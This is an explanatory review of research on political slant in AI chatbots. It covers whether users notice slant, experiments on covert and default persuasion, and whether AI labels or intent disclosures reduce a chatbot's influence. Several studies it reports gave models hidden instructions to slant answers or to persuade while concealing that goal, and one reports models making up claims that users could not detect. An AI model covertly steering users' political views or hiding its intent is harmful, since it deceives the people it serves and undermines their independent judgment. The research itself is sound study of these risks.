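Users can't tell much from a model's published lean about how slanted a particular answer is, so they often have to notice the slant themselves. Many don't expect any.

### What users expect from a chatbot

In October 2025, the Center for News, Technology & Innovation, a research organisation, interviewed 27 Americans and 26 Indians who used chatbots at least weekly and followed current events at least somewhat closely. The interviewees shared their screens and explained what they were doing as they used a chatbot. *Action, Ease & Personalization* (Barchas-Lichtenstein, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) reports that some worried chatbots were biased, while others considered them less biased than other sources. The researchers don't give numbers for either group, because interviews like these can't show how common a view is.

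Several American interviewees thought chatbots were unbiased because they draw on news sources with different points of view. Many Indian interviewees also saw them as neutral aggregators, and one called them "nothing but a library". An American said chatbots don't have opinions and so can't give biased information. Many Indian interviewees used chatbots to escape the bias of the mainstream media, although the models were trained largely on what those media had published.

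Drawing on many outlets reduces slant if the outlets lean different ways and the chatbot gives each a fair weight. Only one interviewee, an American, asked what percentage of an answer came from each source, and whether it might be 70% Fox News and much less CNN.

Most interviewees took the presence of links as proof that an answer was accurate, and few opened them every time. One American saw no need to check because "you can always double check if you want to". Among those who did check, the most common method was to ask a second chatbot, but that won't reveal a slant that both chatbots share.

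They were also more forgiving of chatbots than of the news media. Well over half had received inaccurate information from a chatbot at least once, but nobody had given up on chatbots because of it. When an answer was wrong, they corrected the chatbot and carried on.

These were habitual users, and such people trust chatbots much more than the general public does. According to the Reuters Institute, 44% of chatbot users across the countries it surveys trust news from AI chatbots, compared with 17% of everyone else and 20% of people overall.

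### Why a machine seems objective

People commonly assume that machines are impartial because they have no feelings or interests, which communication researchers call the machine heuristic. This assumption is less reliable for a chatbot than for a pocket calculator, because the chatbot learned from people's writing and from their ratings of its answers. Barchas-Lichtenstein and colleagues also saw automation bias, a tendency to rely too much on automated systems, in the Indian interviewees' trust in aggregated answers.

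People might find chatbots more persuasive if they think chatbots are objective. According to an article in Tech Policy Press, people tend to be more open to a source that seems knowledgeable and free from personal interests. One way to test this is to show people the same messages but vary who they are told wrote them.

In *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, 955 people discussed a conspiracy theory or another poorly supported belief with a language model that tried to talk them out of it. Boissin, Costello and Alonso told some participants that they were talking to an AI and others that they were talking to a human expert. Participants became less confident in their beliefs, and which of the two they were told made no significant difference.

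So an AI doesn't need to seem objective to persuade people. But the comparison was with an expert, whom people may also have considered knowledgeable and fair, and the model was arguing against poorly supported beliefs rather than slanting a political answer. Belief in machine objectivity could still leave users exposed, because someone who thinks chatbots can't have a political side has no reason to look for one.

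### Advice from a slanted chatbot

In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when people use a slanted chatbot without being told about the slant. They recruited 150 Republicans and 149 Democrats online and randomly assigned each a liberal, conservative or neutral version of GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model. Hidden instructions told the slanted versions to answer as a "radical left US Democrat" or a "radical right US Republican" and to avoid words such as "liberal" or "Republican". The researchers tried several instructions and chose ones that produced a clear slant without making it obvious.

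In one task, participants learned about two obscure political topics. One, which conservatives usually support, was either covenant marriage (which has stricter rules on divorce) or a foreign policy in which the United States acts without regard to other countries' views. The other, which liberals usually support, was either zoning for apartment buildings or the Lacey Act of 1900, a law against wildlife trafficking. Participants gave their opinion, sent the chatbot between three and 20 messages, and gave their opinion again. Most used it like a search engine. About 81% began by asking what the topic was, and only about 6% asked for the chatbot's opinion.

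The conservative version had the clearest effect. On topics that liberals usually support, it roughly quadrupled the odds of a more conservative shift among both Democrats and Republicans, compared with the neutral version. On topics that conservatives usually support, it moved Democrats to the right but didn't significantly move Republicans, perhaps because they already agreed with it. The liberal version moved both parties to the left on these topics.

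The liberal version also had no more effect than the neutral version on the liberal topics, because the neutral version had already moved both parties towards supporting them. Fisher and colleagues suggest that people may not follow party lines on obscure issues when they lack guidance from party leaders. For instance, a conservative might like the Lacey Act's criminal penalties. The neutral version may also have leaned left without being instructed to.

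In the other task, participants played a mayor dividing leftover money between education, welfare, public safety and services for veterans. They proposed a split, received feedback from the chatbot, discussed it and then submitted a final split. The table shows how the average budget changed when the chatbot's slant opposed the participant's party.

| Area | Democrats with the conservative version | Republicans with the liberal version |
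|---|---|---|
| Education | down 5.7 points | up 5.0 points |
| Welfare | down 2.7 points | up 3.4 points |
| Public safety | up 3.0 points | down 6.6 points |
| Veterans | up 5.5 points | down 1.8 points |

Both groups moved about 8.4% of their budget towards the other party's priorities, after conversations that averaged five messages. Some of this shift may not be due to slant, because the table compares each group with its own first proposal. Compared with members of the same party who used the neutral version, four of the eight changes were statistically significant. Almost half of participants asked for the chatbot's opinion in this task, so they were treating it as an adviser. The experiment measured budgets immediately afterwards, so it can't show whether the new priorities lasted.

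### How many recognised the slant

After both tasks, Fisher and colleagues asked participants whether the chatbot had been "biased in any way". Among those given a slanted version, 54% said it definitely or probably had been, and the percentage was the same in each party.

Some people would say yes to this question after using any chatbot. The published counts imply that about 15% of participants given the neutral version said yes. If the same share of the other participants would have said yes regardless, only about 45% of those other participants noticed a slant. But the neutral version may have had its own slant, in which case some of that 15% were right.

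The question also didn't cover which way the chatbot leaned, so a Democrat who thought the conservative version was biased towards liberals would have counted as correct. That person might discount everything the chatbot said, but could not correct for its slant.

It is hard to tell how many users would notice slant in ordinary use. The instructions called for hidden slant, which is harder to spot, but also for "radical" positions, which are further from the centre than most commercial models' default answers. Ordinary users also don't have a researcher asking them about bias.

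### Whether those who noticed were protected

Fisher and colleagues found that recognising the slant had no significant effect in either task. They conclude that people who recognised it were influenced about as much as those who didn't, but their analysis can't establish this. If they are right, noticing slant does little to protect users.

They predicted each person's change from the chatbot version and from whether the person had recognised the slant:

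change = b0 + b1 × liberal version + b2 × conservative version + b3 × recognised

The coefficient b3 measures whether people who recognised the slant moved further in one political direction than people who didn't, averaged over both slanted versions, so it doesn't show whether they moved less toward the slant of the version they had used.

Suppose the conservative version moves people ten points to the right if they don't notice its slant, and the liberal version moves them ten points to the left. Suppose also that noticing halves both effects. People who notice the conservative slant then end five points to the left of those who don't, while people who notice the liberal slant end five points to the right. These differences cancel out when averaged, so b3 is about zero. The researchers would have needed to estimate the effect of recognition separately for each version to detect the protection.

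Even then, the sample would have been too small to reliably detect whether noticing the slant gave moderate protection. About 47 Democrats used the conservative version, and they cut education by 5.7 points on average. If noticing halved the effect, those who noticed would have cut it by about 3.9 points and the others by about 7.8. Because the budgets varied so much, comparing the two groups would have detected this difference only about one time in five.

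Fisher and colleagues also acknowledge that they did not choose their sample size with this comparison in mind, and that recognition was not random. A Democrat with firm views on school funding might be both quicker to spot a conservative slant and harder to persuade, which would make noticing look more protective than it is. Someone else might notice the slant only because the chatbot argued unusually forcefully. If forceful arguments are also more persuasive, that would make noticing look useless. Republicans who recognised the slant were also about five years younger on average than those who did not.

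Another limitation is that the researchers asked about bias only once, at the end. Some participants may not have noticed it until they had submitted their final budget, or until the question made them think about it, which would have been too late to affect their decisions. A better experiment would make a random subset of participants aware of the slant before they used the chatbot.

GPT-3.5 is also several generations old. Its answers in the budget task were under six sentences long, which left little room for evidence. Current models can argue at greater length and with more facts, which could make their slant easier or harder to notice.

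### Whether knowing about AI helps

Fisher and colleagues report that participants who said they knew more about AI than most people seemed slightly less affected by slant, and they suggest AI education as a possible remedy. The evidence for this difference is very weak. Of 12 comparisons across the two tasks, only one was significant at the 5% level and two more at the 10% level. It would not be surprising to see at least one result of each kind by chance.

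The one significant result, among Democrats judging the conservative topics, has the same problem as the analysis of recognition. Democrats who reported more AI knowledge moved further from the conservative position, whichever version they had used. This doesn't show that they were influenced less, because a Democrat who followed the liberal version's arguments more closely would also move in this direction. The more knowledgeable Democrats were also almost six years younger on average, which might explain part of the difference.

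People also rated their own knowledge, and did so after using the chatbot. Someone can know how to write a good prompt, or even how a language model works, without knowing what a chatbot has left out about zoning. Fisher and colleagues describe the result as a reason for further studies, and it shouldn't be treated as stronger evidence than that.

### Slant without a telltale technique

A user looking for propaganda might watch for name-calling, appeals to fear or loaded words. Fisher and colleagues used GPT-4, a later OpenAI model, to check the budget conversations for 23 such persuasion techniques. The three versions didn't differ significantly in which techniques they used. All three, including the neutral one, mostly appealed to values or authority, oversimplified the consequences of a choice, and repeated themselves.

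The conservative version talked more about citizens' safety and what a city owes its veterans, while the liberal one talked more about fairness and helping vulnerable people. These are all legitimate concerns for a mayor, and a user could agree with every sentence and still end up with a lopsided budget. People checked only 5% of GPT-4's labels, and only for whether they were reasonable, not whether any were missing. But the difference in emphasis was large, and it matches the instructions.

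In one conversation, for example, a Republican asked the conservative version of the chatbot what multifamily zoning meant, and it gave a fair definition. The participant then supported such zoning because it would help people who can't afford to buy a home. The chatbot agreed that it could provide more housing, but added that some people worry about overcrowding, traffic and falling property values. When the participant suggested that expensive apartments might avoid these problems, the chatbot presented more objections from opponents. The participant thanked it for raising points they hadn't thought of and decided not to support the zoning.

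The chatbot gave objections that real opponents of multifamily zoning make and attributed them to those opponents, without stating opposition of its own. To notice the slant, the participant would have had to ask for supporters' replies or already know them.

### The same facts in a different frame

A chatbot can also introduce slant through the values it appeals to, without changing the facts. In *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios*, Wise, Zhou and colleagues (2025) had 336 Americans discuss US defence spending with one of three chatbots. All three ran on GPT-4 Turbo and gave the same accurate budget information. One framed this information to favour lower spending, for example by stressing what the money could do for schools and healthcare. Another framed it to favour higher spending, and the third was neutral.

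Participants rated their preferred level of spending on an eight-point scale before and after a chat of at least six messages. Compared with users of the neutral chatbot, users of the first chatbot moved towards lower spending and users of the second moved towards higher spending. Fact-checking would not have revealed either slant, because neither chatbot made false claims.

Many people resisted a frame that clashed with their values. About a third of conservatives resisted the chatbot that favoured cuts to defence spending, and more than half of liberals resisted the one that favoured increases. Some became more committed to their original position. In contrast, participants in Fisher and colleagues' study often moved towards the other party's priorities, perhaps because few people have firm views on how a city should divide its leftover money. Defence spending is a more familiar dispute,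 so people may have recognised which side the chatbot was on.

A liberal who hears the case for higher spending and responds by wanting even deeper cuts has moved away from the chatbot's position but hasn't corrected for its slant, which would require working out how far its emphasis was misleading. The study was exploratory, and 178 of the 514 people recruited didn't complete it or meet its requirements. If people who disliked their chatbot were more likely to leave, the remaining sample would understate resistance.

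### People argue less with a machine

Arguing back can protect people from persuasion even if they never identify a slant, but they may argue back less with chatbots. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments by Tomaino and a coauthor, Jung, in which a language model argued against each participant's position on a matter of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. The researchers told some participants that they were talking to an AI and others that they were talking to another person.

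Participants who thought they were talking to an AI changed their minds more. They also disagreed less, used words such as "but" and "however" less often, and gave fewer reasons for their own view. Arguing protects people from being persuaded because they have to come up with reasons for what they already think, which strengthens their original opinion.

Tomaino traces the difference to a belief that an AI can't be persuaded. In pilot studies, people said that an AI either has no real opinions or has fixed ones that somebody programmed. Changing another person's mind is satisfying, but there seems little point in trying to change a machine's. The CNTI interviewee who said that chatbots have no opinions used a similar idea to argue that they can't be biased. The belief could therefore make users less likely to look for slant and less likely to argue with it.

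Three changes to the experiment support this explanation. Participants argued more with the AI, and its advantage shrank, when the researchers told them it could be persuaded or asked them to persuade it. The AI also lost its advantage when participants received a one-way message, since they couldn't argue with either source.

Other experiments have not found the same advantage for AI. Boissin and colleagues' participants responded about equally to an AI and a supposed human expert, perhaps because people don't argue much with experts either. In *Can (A)I Change Your Mind?* (2025), 200 people discussed controversial policies in Hebrew and changed their opinions about as much with language models as with human partners. Political topics may also provoke more argument than exercise does, whether people are talking to an AI or a person. Tomaino's explanation is plausible, but how far it applies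 to politics is uncertain.

Some users argue with chatbots. One Republican in Fisher and colleagues' budget task told the liberal version that veterans deserved money more than welfare recipients did, and that welfare discouraged people from working. The participant kept the veterans' share at 30% but doubled welfare from 10% to 20% and cut public safety, which they hadn't mentioned in the conversation, from 30% to 10%. This shows that someone can object to a chatbot's advice and still follow much of it, though one case can't show that people give way most on what they don't defend.

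Arguing with a chatbot also strengthens a user's existing opinion whether or not the chatbot is right, so the effect is closer to discounting everything the chatbot says than to correcting for its slant.

### Slant towards the user's own side

People probably notice slant more readily when it goes against them. News audiences show this pattern, known as hostile media perception, and when people rated 24 models, Republicans saw a stronger leftward slant than Democrats did. But Democrats also saw a leftward slant, so people can recognise slant in their favour, at least when someone asks them to compare two answers and look for it.

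In ordinary use, people have to decide for themselves when to check an AI's answer. The CNTI interviewees mostly did so when the stakes were high or when the answer conflicted with what they already believed. One Indian user, for example, checked whether ChatGPT's answers on gold prices matched their own thinking. Users with this habit can catch errors that contradict their expectations, but they miss errors that fit them.

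Fisher and colleagues' example conversations follow the same pattern. Participants were generally comfortable learning from a version that shared their politics. With a version from the other side, some accepted its advice, while others became frustrated and argued. The 54% recognition rate in both parties doesn't show whether people recognize slant more often when they disagree with it, because each party's figure combines people who used a version that shared their politics with people who used one that opposed them.

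It is also unclear whether people shift more when a chatbot's slant matches their own politics. Fisher and colleagues write in their discussion that participants did, but the largest average budget changes in their study came from Democrats using the conservative version and Republicans using the liberal one. People who already agree with a chatbot have less room to move towards it, so a small shift doesn't mean that they noticed its slant and resisted it.

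If users do miss slant more often when it favors their own views, the same answer will most mislead the people who already agree with it. Say a chatbot reports that domestic buyers bear 70% of a tariff's cost, and that figure is six points too high because of slant. Someone who supports tariffs may find it suspicious and correct for half of the slant, ending at 67%. Someone who opposes tariffs sees nothing odd and accepts 70%. Since most leading models lean mildly to the left, users on the left may have the least protection, because they have little reason to question answers that sound right and may think of a chatbot that leans their way as neutral.

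## How far slanted answers move opinion in ordinary use

Users often miss slant and undercorrect for the slant they do notice, so the harm depends on how far an uncorrected answer shifts their opinions. Most experiments on AI persuasion have tested instructed slant, and those experiments report the largest effects. Someone who asks ChatGPT or Claude about a tariff is more likely to get default slant, which nobody requested.

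### Reading a default summary

Yale University's *AI's hidden bias* (2026) describes an experiment on default slant that Matthew Shu, Daniel Karell and two colleagues published in *PNAS Nexus* in March 2026. The 1,912 participants read short summaries of two events in American history: the Seattle General Strike, a five-day stoppage in February 1919, and the Third World Liberation Front protests of 1968, when students demanded greater representation of ethnic minorities in academia.

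Some participants read the Wikipedia entries. Others read summaries that GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, wrote in response to either a plain request or an instruction to use a liberal or conservative framing. The AI summaries were all factually accurate and differed only in framing, tone and emphasis.

Participants then gave their opinions on related questions, such as whether strikes are appropriate and whether schools should use the curriculum to advance social justice. The researchers scored the answers from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal). *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs* (Dolan, 2026) reports an average of 3.47 for readers of Wikipedia and 3.57 for readers of the default AI summaries. The same 0.10-point gap would appear if one reader in ten moved a full point to the left and nobody else moved.

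The summaries with a liberal framing also moved liberals, moderates and conservatives to the left. The summaries with a conservative framing moved readers to the right overall, but the effect was statistically significant only among conservatives. In Fisher and colleagues' experiment, the conservative version of GPT-3.5 moved Democrats too, perhaps because they talked with it instead of reading a fixed text.

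The default summaries therefore moved opinion in the same direction as summaries written to be liberal, which fits the mild leftward lean that most tests find. But Shu and colleagues deliberately chose little-known events, because settled opinions are harder to change. Karell told Dolan that summaries of the September 11 attacks or the January 6 riot would probably have had no effect. The result applies best to subjects on which readers have few opinions, and readers might well ask a chatbot about those subjects.

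Wikipedia is also an imperfect neutral baseline. If its entries on these events lean left, the 0.10 gap understates how far GPT-4o's summaries were from neutral. If they lean right, Wikipedia accounts for part of the gap. Both events were protests with left-wing aims, so the experiment can't show whether a default summary of a tax revolt would have moved readers to the left too.

### Default slant in conversation

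Aldahoul and colleagues tested default and instructed slant in the same experiment. Some participants talked with a model that answered naturally, and others with a model instructed to argue for a side. The researchers measured whether participants moved towards the model's political position.

Models instructed to argue for a side clearly shifted opinion, while those that answered naturally had no detectable effect. The estimate for the latter was precise enough to rule out even the smallest shift that the researchers had decided in advance to count as meaningful.

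This result doesn't rule out an effect below that threshold, so it is compatible with the small shift in the Yale experiment. The formats also differ, since users in a conversation can ask about whatever an answer leaves out, while readers of a summary get only the model's emphasis.

Evidence from elections, however, suggests that conversations with general-purpose chatbots can shift political views. In *Hidden Persuaders* (Potter, Lai and colleagues, 2024), voters discussed Joe Biden and Donald Trump with a model, while a control group answered political questions instead. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) cites this study as evidence of such shifts, along with a 2026 preprint by Yousefi and Madsen, *How AI chatbots shape political attitudes when they are not prompted to persuade*. But in *Hidden Persuaders* the researchers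 chose the topic, and few people ask a chatbot about candidates unprompted.

### Eight weeks of covert argument

An experiment is closer to ordinary use when participants choose what to talk about. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 people a chatbot for eight weeks and randomly assigned them to three groups.

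The first group used a custom-built chatbot with hidden instructions. Whenever a particular economic policy came up naturally, it argued against the user's initial view without revealing that it was trying to persuade them. The second group used an unmodified chatbot throughout. The third used an unmodified chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

| Treatment | Shift in attitude | Shift on a yes-or-no question about the policy |
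|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks of covert argument | 0.034 standard deviations | 1 percentage point |
| One openly persuasive conversation | 0.36 standard deviations | 21 percentage points |

If attitudes follow a bell curve, a shift of 0.034 standard deviations would move someone from the 50th percentile to just past the 51st, and a shift of 0.36 would move them past the 64th.

The covert effect depends on how often the policy came up, how much each argument moved the user, and how much of that movement had faded by the end. Fading can explain only part of the gap between the covert effect and the effect of one open conversation. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), a study of instructed persuasion in Britain, 36 to 42% of a conversation's effect remained after a month. If the covert arguments were spread evenly over eight weeks and faded at that rate, about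 half of their combined effect would have remained. Without fading, the shift would have been about 0.07 standard deviations, a fifth of the effect of one open conversation.

The policy may seldom have come up. Suppose a participant sent five messages a day, or 280 over the eight weeks. If 5 to 18% of them were political, as in the queries Jonathan Nagler examined, 14 to 50 would have been political. If one in 50 of those concerned the chosen policy, the chatbot would have had at most about one chance to influence the participant's view of it.

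Covert arguments may also be weaker than open ones, since a chatbot can't argue a point at length without revealing its purpose. If the effect is small mainly because participants rarely asked about politics, people who ask every day could be affected much more than the average participant. They have less to worry about if the main reason is that the arguments were weak.

The experiment tested instructed slant, so its result is only a rough guide to the effects of default slant. The chatbot argued against each person's view, so it pushed supporters and opponents of the policy in opposite directions. A default slant pushes everyone in the same direction, including people who already agree and have less room to move. It can also affect answers on many subjects, while this chatbot argued about one.

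### Why one-off experiments find larger effects

Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger of AI persuasion to democracy, because a chatbot can't force its users into an openly persuasive conversation. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose to Democratic Societies* (Chen and colleagues, 2025) helps explain this by dividing persuasion into two necessary steps, receiving a message and then accepting it.

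Survey experiments ensure that participants receive the message. In one of Chen and colleagues' experiments, participants had to stay on the page for at least 30 seconds while they watched a video or discussed the minimum wage with a chatbot. This design measures how persuasive the message is to people who receive it. Multiplying that effect by the number of chatbot users would greatly overstate the total effect on opinion, because most users never have such a conversation.

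Political conversations with AI have large effects on the people who have them. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, reports that *The Levers of Political Persuasion* covered more than 42,000 people and 19 models, and that the conversations moved attitudes by about 10 points on a 100-point scale. A conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a static message from the same model. For GPT-4.5, the difference was 52%.

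Hackenburg and colleagues found an even larger effect in conversations that lasted a median of 14 minutes. The models wrote 294 words per reply and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited the models to replies of human length and speed, the number of claims fell to about 12 and the persuasive effect fell by 4.2 points. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants could hardly tell when a model was making things up.

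Covert argument may also have done so little because a chatbot that slips a point about a policy into an answer has room for only a few claims. Default answers often contain arguments for both sides, so the claims that favour one side may be offset by others in the same text.

Getting people's attention is another obstacle to persuading them with AI. Simon cites an estimate by Chen and colleagues that, including the cost of reaching people, persuading one voter costs $48 to $75 with a language model and $100 with traditional campaign methods. AI conversations are more effective than typical political advertisements, but by this estimate a campaign using them would save only a quarter to a half of its costs per persuaded voter.

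Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, looks for effects outside experiments and finds hardly any. One campaign in the 2026 midterms had an AI chatbot text voters, and 1.7% replied. Of those, 10 to 20% kept texting for an hour or more, which is at most about three in every thousand voters contacted. Tadepalli also cites covert influence operations run from Russia, China and Iran using ChatGPT. None of the five operations in OpenAI's first report on such campaigns drew much engagement from real people.

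His evidence from the election result is weaker. Republicans bought about 90% of the AI-generated advertising, yet polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. Polls can be wrong for many reasons, and this evidence concerns advertisements rather than conversations with an AI.

A campaign's chatbot has to get people's attention before it can persuade them, and that is difficult. This difficulty does much less to protect people from the default slant of a chatbot they already use, because a person who asks ChatGPT about a tariff is already paying attention. Their exposure to the slant is limited by how often they ask about politics.

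### Voters who looked for facts

*Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?*, from the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, reports a representative survey of 2,499 UK adults around the 2024 general election. Of those who used chatbots, 32% had used them for information directly relevant to their vote, which amounts to 13% of eligible voters. The 13% is higher than Pew's 8% for the American midterms, but the surveys asked different questions.

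The researchers then ran randomised trials with 2,858 people. Participants rated their agreement with true and false claims about immigration, climate change, criminal justice and vaccines on a seven-point scale. They researched two of the topics using either a chatbot or a search engine, then rated the claims again.

Participants believed more of the true claims and fewer of the false ones on the topics they had researched, and chatbots improved their beliefs almost exactly as much as search engines did. This held for all four topics, and even when the researchers instructed the chatbots to be more persuasive. It is good evidence that asking a chatbot about politics does not generally leave people believing more falsehoods.

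The trials are much weaker evidence about slant because they measured belief in factual claims, not support for policies. Someone who read an answer that cited only four of the ten tariff studies could score better on a test about those four and still end up with a less accurate view of the research as a whole. In the Yale experiment, accurate summaries changed opinions through emphasis alone.

The comparison with search engines is still useful because people who stop using chatbots will look for information elsewhere. The UK AI Security Institute notes that it tested a few models in short sessions, in one country and during one election, so newer models might give different results.

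### When a small effect reaches many people

A shift in opinion too small to matter to one person can matter when millions of people share it. The University of Bath's *Can AI persuade us?* describes the main risk of AI persuasion as how widely and quickly it could spread in a coordinated way, more than the power of any single message.

Shifts in individual opinion change the average more when they go in the same direction. Suppose a million people use a chatbot whose answers move each of them at random, with a standard deviation of five points and no common direction. The shifts to the left and right mostly cancel out, so the average shift is typically about 0.005 points. If the chatbot instead moves everyone one point to the left, the average shift is one point, however many people use it. Adapting answers to each user's politics would mostly push people apart, but the effects of a default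 slant that nearly all leading models share would not cancel out.

Velez and colleagues measured an average covert effect of one percentage point across everyone who used the covertly persuasive chatbot, including people who may never have raised the policy. If about half of voters use chatbots and a slant moves their votes by the same one point on average, half a percent of the electorate changes sides. In a two-party race with ten million voters, that is 50,000 people, which moves the margin by 100,000 votes, or one percentage point.

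Political advertising has effects of a similar size. *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary in *Nature*, puts the effect of advertising on vote choice at less than one percentage point and notes that such shifts can matter a great deal in close races. Campaigns on both sides advertise, so their effects partly offset each other, but a slant shared by the leading chatbots would have no opposing slant to offset it.

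The calculation applies a result from instructed slant to default slant and treats a changed opinion about one policy as a changed vote. No experiment supports either assumption for default slant. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found that AI conversations can have sizeable effects on political behaviour, but Hackenburg and colleagues note that effects on attitudes and behaviour can be uncorrelated. A shift in opinion is therefore a poor guide to how many votes, donations or signatures will follow.

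Most people also rarely ask chatbots about politics, as the usage surveys showed, and have many other sources, such as television, friends and rival news sites. These can counteract a slanted answer, although people with the same politics often hear the same slant from several of them.

The effect also depends on what chatbots replace. Someone who switches from a strongly partisan website to a mildly left-leaning chatbot may get less slanted information than before, whichever side the website was on, but someone who would otherwise have read several newspapers from both sides may get more slanted information.

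The argument about scale is sound, but it applies only if slanted answers shift users' opinions on average. Aldahoul and colleagues ran the best direct test so far of default slant on familiar issues and found no effect of meaningful size. The concern is more convincing for obscure subjects, where the Yale experiment found a measurable shift and users are less likely to encounter other sources.

### Whether effects build up over years

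No study has yet measured how years of exposure to a chatbot's default slant affect people's opinions. The Yale participants read their summaries once, and the eight-week experiment tested a chatbot given covert instructions. Karell suspects that small effects could add up in people who often ask chatbots for facts, but says this needs more research.

Whether the effects of slanted answers add up depends on how quickly they fade. Suppose someone reads one slanted answer a month, and each shifts their opinion by 0.10 on the five-point scale from the Yale experiment. If 40% of the accumulated shift survives from each month to the next, the total levels off at about 0.17.

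Persuasion doesn't seem to fade that steadily. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months after their conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, about 14% of its original size. Losing 60% every month would have left only 1% after five months. If 14% of each answer's effect were permanent, the monthly reader would have moved by almost a full point after five years, enough to turn a moderate into a clear liberal.

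The actual effect is probably much smaller than that. The tenth answer with the same emphasis is likely to move a reader less than the first, and people can encounter opposing arguments between answers. The fading rates also come from conversations in which a model tried hard to persuade, so the effect of a default answer may fade faster or more slowly.

Measuring how far slanted answers move opinion in ordinary use would take a large experiment. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.034 standard deviations, researchers would need about 13,600 people in each of two groups. About 4,900 per group would be enough if they also measured attitudes beforehand and those attitudes correlated at 0.8 with the later ones. If the true effect were half as large, they would need four times as many people.

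They would also need to cover many subjects at once. A default slant too weak to change anyone's mind about tariffs could still affect which party people prefer if it also appears in answers about housing, crime and history. A study lasting years would have to keep an old model running or accept that the slant might change with each new version.

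## What warnings and labels do to a chatbot's influence

One way to protect people from a slanted answer is to tell them about the slant before they read it. Fisher and colleagues couldn't establish whether knowing about slant helps, because they had no control over which participants noticed it. Researchers who test labels and warnings avoid this problem by giving a notice to some participants at random. If those participants move less towards the chatbot's position than the others do, the notice has reduced the chatbot's influence. But this result doesn't show whether they corrected for the slant or gave less weight to everything the chatbot wrote.

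### How a warning could work

Most of these experiments draw on consumer research. In 1994, Marian Friestad and Peter Wright proposed that people learn to recognize when and how someone is trying to change their mind, and use this "persuasion knowledge" to protect themselves. For example, a car buyer who knows the salesman earns a commission will probably be wary of his enthusiasm for the most expensive model. Psychologists use the term forewarning for telling people in advance that someone will try to persuade them.

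People who have been warned may resist a message because they think of objections as they read. They may also resist because they feel that someone is threatening their freedom to make up their own minds, a response psychologists call reactance. Reactance is a poor basis for correction because it has nothing to do with whether the message is true. Thinking of objections is more useful, provided that people give up the ones that turn out to be weak.

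*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) uses this theory to explain why some notices should work better than others. People respond to a notice if it reveals an intent they hadn't recognised. A notice that only identifies the source may not change their response.

### Labels that identify an AI

An AI-identity label tells people they are dealing with an AI or reading its text. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) tested such labels on written messages. They had GPT-4o argue for four policies that few people have firm views on, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Each of the 1,601 American participants read one message. The researchers told some that an expert AI model had written it, told others that a human policy expert had, and did not tell the rest who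 wrote it.

On average, the messages raised support for the policies by 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. The AI label changed this increase by only 0.11 points compared with no label, and the margin of error rules out a reduction of more than about a fifth. The label also didn't affect how accurate people thought the messages were. Older participants, however, responded less favourably to a message labelled as AI-written than to one labelled as an expert's.

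Many readers learned from the label that an AI had written the message. Without the label, 39% thought a person had written it, 31% thought an AI had, and the rest weren't sure. With the label, about 95% believed an AI had written it, yet they gave the message about as much weight as readers who saw no label. Describing the AI as an expert may have offset some distrust. But Boissin and colleagues also found that people in a conversation were no less persuaded by an AI than by a supposed human expert.

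Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested a label on a chatbot in July 2026, just before EU rules began to require chatbots to identify themselves. They had 1,500 British adults each discuss one of 60 policies with GPT-5.6 Terra, an OpenAI model. They chose these policies because an earlier experiment had found people relatively easy to persuade on them. Hidden instructions told the chatbot to argue for the policy with facts and evidence and not to reveal that it was trying to persuade. The conversations lasted two to six rounds.

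One group saw no notice, while a second saw a card with the EU's "AI generated" badge before the conversation and banners above and below the chat window during it. Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale in the first group and 13.1 in the second. After adjusting for participants' initial views, the researchers estimated the difference at 0.06 points, with a margin of error of about two points.

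People noticed the label, since 98% of those shown it remembered it afterwards. But 98% of those shown no label also knew they had been talking to a chatbot, and 29.5% of them falsely remembered seeing a label. AI-identity labels on chatbots therefore give users almost no new information, and Gallegos and colleagues' experiment suggests that most readers wouldn't discount the text much even if the information were new.

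### Disclosing what a chatbot has been told to do

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr showed a third group an intent disclosure, which told them what the chatbot had been instructed to argue for and how. The card carried the same AI label, followed by the words "This chatbot is instructed to change your opinion" and the position the chatbot would defend. It also included the main part of the chatbot's instructions, including the order to hide its goal. Participants had to stay on the page for at least ten seconds, and during the conversation a banner reminded them of the chatbot's purpose.

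Support for the policy rose by 6.3 points in this group, about half as much as in the other two. The chatbot had no information about which notice a participant had seen, so it behaved the same way for everyone. The researchers estimated that the disclosure reduced persuasion on all 60 policies, but their statistical method pulls the estimates for single policies towards the average.

The participants' reactions fit the theory of persuasion knowledge. Compared with those who saw only the AI label, those who saw the disclosure were more aware that the chatbot had tried to persuade them (by 0.7 points on a seven-point scale) and reported thinking of more objections. Of those who saw the disclosure, 15.5% openly disagreed with the chatbot at least once, compared with 7.5% of the label-only group. They weren't significantly angrier, so reactance is probably not the main explanation. They also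 didn't rush to finish, writing slightly more messages than people who saw no notice.

Only 79% of participants remembered the intent disclosure afterwards. If the disclosure affected only those participants, it reduced persuasion among them by about 8.6 points. That is a strong assumption, because someone can become more careful after reading a disclosure and later forget having read it.

The experiment can't show which part of the disclosure mattered, because participants learned the chatbot's goal, its method and its instruction to conceal the goal all at once. The instruction to conceal the goal may have made the chatbot seem dishonest, and a campaign whose chatbot was open about its purpose couldn't truthfully include it in a disclosure. Participants who received the full disclosure still moved by 6.3 points, so an intent disclosure leaves a considerable part of the chatbot's influence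 in place.

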